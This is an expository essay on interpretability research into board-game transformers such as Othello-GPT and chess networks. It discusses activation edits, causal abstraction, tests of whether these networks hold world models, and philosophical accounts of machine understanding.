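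Leela can still be tested with another piece's move. Suppose Black is to move, with a queen on c7, and White has a pawn on c5 whose only protector is the pinned knight on e4. A white pawn on f3 protects the knight, and other pieces keep the game balanced. The queen can safely take on c5 because the pinned knight can't recapture. If an edit removes the pin, the knight should protect c5 again, and the capture should become less probable. The capture is legal on the real board, so the mask doesn't affect it, and the edit doesn't touch the queen or the c5 pawn.

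Maia-2 may be the easiest network to start with, because Jiao and colleagues already have probes for pinned knights. It has only two transformer blocks, so an edit after the first leaves only one block that could restore the pin. But its tokens don't correspond to squares, and the existing probe detects whether any knight is pinned, so the first test positions should contain only one white knight.

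## What updating shows about concepts held as a network

Most experiments so far change one fact and check one or two others. To show that a network holds its concepts as a connected system, experiments would need to find that changing any one concept changes the others as the rules require, from many starting positions and in many combinations of edits. Interpretability researchers call the exact version of this requirement causal abstraction.

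### Edit and run, or change and apply the rules

Causal abstraction compares a neural network with a simple algorithm that might describe it. The algorithm has variables, such as the owner of each disc and the legality of each move, and a mechanism computes each variable's value from other variables. An alignment pairs each variable with part of the network's activations, such as a probe's direction.

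A researcher can then get an answer in two ways, and for a faithful description they agree:

r(N(E(h))) = f(c(B))

On the left, h is the network's activations, E edits them, N runs the remaining layers, and r reads a fact from the result. On the right, B is the board, c makes the same change to the board by hand, and f applies the rules.

Definitions differ in how much the algorithm and the network must agree. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires agreement for every input and every intervention. An algorithm that passes describes how the network computes each variable, including variables that never reach the output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares only the final outputs and counts each match as one piece of evidence for the algorithm. Because nobody can try every edit, Geiger, Ibeling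 and colleagues also define approximate versions in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which allow degrees of faithfulness.

Geiger's team had to extend the theory to cover edits like those in Othello-GPT. An ordinary intervention fixes a variable at some value, regardless of what would normally set it. But the direction for the disc on C4 can involve all 512 numbers in the residual stream, and so can the direction for D4, so fixing the numbers for one would also fix them for the other. The extended theory allows edits that change one direction while the network computes the rest of the vector.

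The theory also helps with pin edits, which have no edited board to compare against. In a causal model, a researcher can set the pin to "no" and leave the rook, the knight and the king unchanged, so that only the facts the algorithm computes from the pin change.

Whether editing a network's activations to remove a pin frees the pinned knight depends on which algorithm the network runs. A program could find the legal moves by trying each move and checking whether it leaves the king under attack, without representing pins at all. If the edit doesn't free the knight, the network may work this way, and its concepts could still be consistent.

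### Twenty-four edits to one line

The Othello line from the first section has three discs, starting at the edge, and then an empty square. A small algorithm for it has five variables: the owner of each disc, the number of discs that a move on the empty square would flip along the line, and whether the line makes that move legal, which it does if the number is above zero.

Each disc can be mine or yours, which gives eight arrangements. Flipping one disc in each of them gives 24 possible edits.

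| What the rules require | Number of edits |
|---|---|
| Legality changes | 10 |
| Legality stays the same, but the number of flipped discs changes | 2 |
| Neither changes | 12 |

A network unaffected by the edit would still get legality right in 14 of the 24 cases. Legal moves test only the last variable in the algorithm, and Othello-GPT never outputs the number of flipped discs. The published disc edits therefore meet the output version of the condition fairly well, but the stricter version remains mostly untested.

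Combinations of edits are a harder test. Suppose a line is "mine, yours, yours, empty". Changing the first disc to yours makes the move illegal, while changing the second to mine leaves it legal. Making both changes gives "yours, mine, yours, empty", where the move is legal because it flips one disc, so the effects of the two edits aren't additive. If the first edit worked only by lowering the move's score, it would also lower the score here, and the network would wrongly reject the move. Lee and colleagues' edits to several discs had errors close to zero, which is encouraging, but a low average could hide failures on pairs like this one.

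### What kind of understanding the edits support

Li and colleagues and Nanda's team took their successful edits as evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal model of the board. Yuan and Søgaard describe a world model, in these two papers' sense, as a mapping of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves structure. For instance, if a move turns one board into another, the same move should turn the network's representation of the first board into its representation of the second.

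Two recent philosophical accounts go further and credit the network with a kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels. A network has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, and state-of-the-world understanding if it keeps an up-to-date representation of how things stand. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that ties many facts together. They place Othello-GPT at the second level.

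Their opponent is a sceptic who compares the board in Othello-GPT with the jet streams in a climate model. An expert could recover the jet streams from the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply with three arguments:

- A linear probe can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple form.
- The probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together. When Beckmann and Queloz reduced the directions to two dimensions, the rows and columns of the board formed rough lines.
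- Edits to the board change the predicted moves.

The third argument matters most, because the first two concern only how the network stores the board. Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about the second argument. They did not test whether the network uses this layout. The probing method may also produce some of it, since Li's team had found a weaker version with probes trained on random projections of the moves.

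Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the network treats the squares as a system of facts rather than one by one. Their evidence for this is weaker. It comes from the latent saliency maps of the network trained on championship games, which highlight many squares far from the predicted move. They compare this with the way an expert's move depends on the whole board. But the maps show only that edits to many squares affect the predicted move, not that they affect it in the right way. There is also separate evidence that this network doesn't represent the board consistently.

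Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a less demanding standard for understanding, meant for machines as well as people. A system understands a property of a target if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorizing examples, stable conventions connect the model to the target, and the system can derive predictions from the model. In Othello-GPT, for example, one convention is that a certain token stands for a disc on C4. Freeborn concludes that the network understands both the board and the legal moves in this sense. He relies more on edits than on probes, particularly edits that produce boards no game can reach, because memorized move patterns would be a poor guide on such boards.

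Freeborn also mentions a stronger kind of understanding, causal understanding, but does not develop it. A system with causal understanding would make correct predictions when someone intervenes on the target, for example by turning over one disc on a real Othello board. Othello-GPT takes only moves as input, so it cannot receive this information, and editing its activations is the nearest equivalent. Coherent updates after such an edit would be evidence of causal understanding, and so far that evidence is much better for legal moves than for anything else on the board.

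### The same board after different games

If a network tracks the board, it should not matter how the game reached a position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this without access to the network's activations. The test takes two Othello games that lead to the same board, samples 30 continuations from the network after the first game, and checks that every move in them also gets at least 1% probability after the second. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold. A second test uses two different boards and checks whether the network accepts different continuations where the rules require it.

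They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' own networks. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Same board: continuations match | Different boards: precision | Different boards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the differences the network makes that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it makes.

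The score of 0.00 for the championship network probably overstates the problem. This network imitates good players, and the order of the opening moves may indicate who is playing and what they tend to do next. The network could then rate a legal but unusual move at 2% after one game and 0.5% after the other, even if it represents both boards correctly. One such move is enough to fail.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Vafa's team let the networks play, but sometimes replaced the chosen move with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of replacement at each move, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and with a 10% chance only 5% did. At the 1% rate, about 45% of 60-move games would have at least one replacement, so the network made an illegal move in roughly three-quarters of those games. The network trained on random games stayed legal in at least 96% of games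 in every condition, even when the researchers replaced half the moves with the ones it rated lowest.

Cao and colleagues conclude from this that a network can make nearly all legal moves and have a board that probes can read, while probably memorizing statistics of familiar sequences. But the older measures did show some sign of this in the championship network, which makes more illegal moves than the other network and has a board that probes read less accurately.

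The two networks learned from different kinds of games, and one had over a hundred times as many games as the other. The amount of data might explain some of the contrast, but Vafa's experiments with taxi routes in Manhattan suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. A network trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes did no better at recognizing identical situations than one trained on 2.9 million exact shortest routes (0.05 against 0.10). A network trained on 91 million random routes scored 0.50. Random play and random driving lead to situations that a sensible player or driver would avoid, which may force a network to track where things are.

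The main Othello edits used the network trained on random games, which passes Vafa's tests, so the two kinds of evidence support each other there. The evidence doesn't carry over to the championship network, which Beckmann and Queloz use in their argument about a system of facts.

The other lesson is about how edits are scored. An edit normally counts as successful if the next move is right, but Vafa's team shows that this test can reveal very little. In a game of Connect Four with columns a thousand discs high, played until the board is full, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it represents nothing at all. The taxi network trained on random routes scores 1.00 on a test of the next turn but 0.50 on a test of whole continuations.

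For an edited disc, the obvious remedy is to continue the game and check whether later moves also fit the edited board. The continuation has to avoid moves that erase the difference between the real and edited boards. For example, if an edit changes "mine, yours, yours, empty" to "mine, mine, yours, empty" and I then play on the empty square, the two boards become identical.

A deeper difficulty, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, is that attention at a given layer can draw on earlier tokens only at the same depth. Othello-GPT finishes its representation of the board after move 20 in its middle layers, too late for the early layers at move 21 to use it. The network therefore largely rebuilds the board from the list of moves each time. An edit at move 20 can reach the next prediction only through the later layers and may well be lost. Researchers could repeat the edit at every new token, but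 they would then have to work out the new edited board themselves, when they wanted to test whether the network could do that.

This also weakens the case for a homomorphism. The network's representations correspond to the right boards, but the network doesn't compute each board by applying a move to the previous one.

### Does the order of moves matter in chess?

Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on a chess network, comparing activations instead of continuations. They found that games reaching the same position by different move orders produced more similar activations than random pairs of games did. They concluded that the network's representation depends on the position rather than on the order of moves that led to it.

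Their definition of path independence requires the activations to match, but the test shows only that they are more similar than those of random pairs. Random pairs are also an easy comparison. Two routes to the same chess position usually contain much the same moves in a different order, so the activations could be similar because the moves are. Comparing sequences that share nearly all their moves but end in different positions would show whether the similarity comes from the moves or the position.

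Even very similar activations can lead to different moves, so Vafa's test would be a useful addition. It would be particularly interesting here because this network, like the championship Othello network, learned from human games, though it had 94 million of them. A more direct check for edits is to delete the same piece after two different move orders and see whether the predicted moves change in the same way.

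### One board, many local rules

Beckmann and Queloz accept both that Othello-GPT has a world model and that it is a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board, as Lin and colleagues describe it, although the second claim can sound like a denial of the first. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms and use Othello-GPT as an example. It has rules for updating particular squares, detectors for particular patterns, and "clock neurons" that favour edge squares late in the game because moves there are more often legal then.

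The two readings are compatible as far as the disc edits go. One program might decide whether a move is legal by walking along each line from the empty square, and another by checking a list of every pattern that makes a move legal. If the list is complete, both give the same answer for every board, including edited ones, so both satisfy the causal abstraction condition with discs as the input and legal moves as the output. The network trained on random games seems to be a real example of this, since it recognizes identical boards almost perfectly while many of its neurons follow local rules.

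The limits on attention also make local rules less surprising. A person keeps a board in mind and flips a few discs after each move, but a transformer that can't look up its own finished board has to piece the position together from partial information. Rules that are usually right help with this.

The readings do conflict on how unified the network's understanding is. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems typically have a "fractured" understanding, made of parts that work locally but give each other little support. If the network uses one general rule to decide which moves are legal, its success in one corner of the board is good evidence that it will succeed in the others. That evidence is much weaker if it uses separate detectors, because training may have produced a good detector for one corner and a poor one for another. Beckmann and Queloz would call using a single rule principled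 understanding. Their main example is a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, and they don't claim that Othello-GPT has this kind of understanding.

Flipping discs on common lines can't decide this. Other edits could:

| Edit | If one general rule decides legality | If separate local rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a rare, long line | the new move appears | the new move may be missing |
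| Disable the neurons for one pattern | moves change all over the board | mainly one move changes |
| Weaken the requirement to enclose a disc | all squares accept more moves | no single edit does this |

Singh and colleagues have tried only the second of these in Othello-GPT. The damage was partly specific to the matching pattern, which is evidence for local rules. Because the damage was not confined to that pattern, the rules also seem to share some neurons. In the networks that Chawla's team trained on two games, steering one short path moved nearly all the probability from one game's moves to the other's, so a network built from local rules can still have a common switch that selects among them.

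### Unnatural activations

An edited vector may be unlike anything the network produces on its own. If so, the network's behaviour after an edit might give little evidence of how it normally works.

This is hard to believe for the successful edits. A vector from outside the normal range should produce confused output, and there is no obvious reason for that output to match the legal moves on the edited board across a thousand positions. Davis and colleagues' random edits in chess barely changed the output, which is also evidence against this explanation, though random edits are a weak control.

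Their data also suggest that editing made the network less reliable. The standard deviation of the probability on legal moves was 0.016 without an edit and 0.19 after one. The average after an edit was 0.888, so some edits must have done much worse than that. Edit strengths more than about ten times the one they used made the network output nonsense.

Using the network's own activations doesn't guarantee a natural result, because the sum of two natural vectors may not be natural. When Davis's team added a real vector from later in the same game, the predictions were worse than with the artificial direction.

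A more careful method is the interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it has on another input. For a disc stored along a direction w of length 1, it is

x′ = x + (w·x₂ − w·x)w

Here x is the vector from the game under study, and x₂ is the vector from another game in which the disc has the desired colour. The edit replaces only the part of x along w, using a value that the network produced, so there is no need to choose a strength. The combination of that value with the rest of x may still be unusual, particularly on a board that no game can reach.

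The objection is stronger when an edit fails. Suppose a researcher deletes a rook and a probe still detects the pin. The network may hold the two facts separately, or the edited vector may be so unusual that the layers computing pins no longer work properly. An interchange edit that fails in the same way would make the first explanation more likely.

### Whether the network normally uses what an edit changes

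An edit shows that a representation can steer the output, but it may do so through a route the network hardly uses in ordinary play. Beckmann and Queloz describe a related problem in language models. Researchers found a mechanism that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are often outweigh it. Anyone who tested only the first mechanism would misjudge what the model does.

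Editing the board inside Othello-GPT leaves the list of moves played unchanged, so any route from those moves to the prediction that bypasses the board should still favour the moves that were legal before the edit. Those moves mostly disappear from the predictions, which suggests that such a route is not the main one. Nanda's team suspected that the network might rely on simpler shortcuts late in the game, but their edits removed most of the error there too.

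A strong enough edit might overpower a route that normally dominates, so the result is most convincing when the edited signal is about as strong as it naturally is in the network. It would also help to erase the board from the activations and test whether the network can still find legal moves. Singh's team has already erased the board to look for a second copy with a new probe. Running the remaining layers on those activations would show how much the network depends on the first copy.
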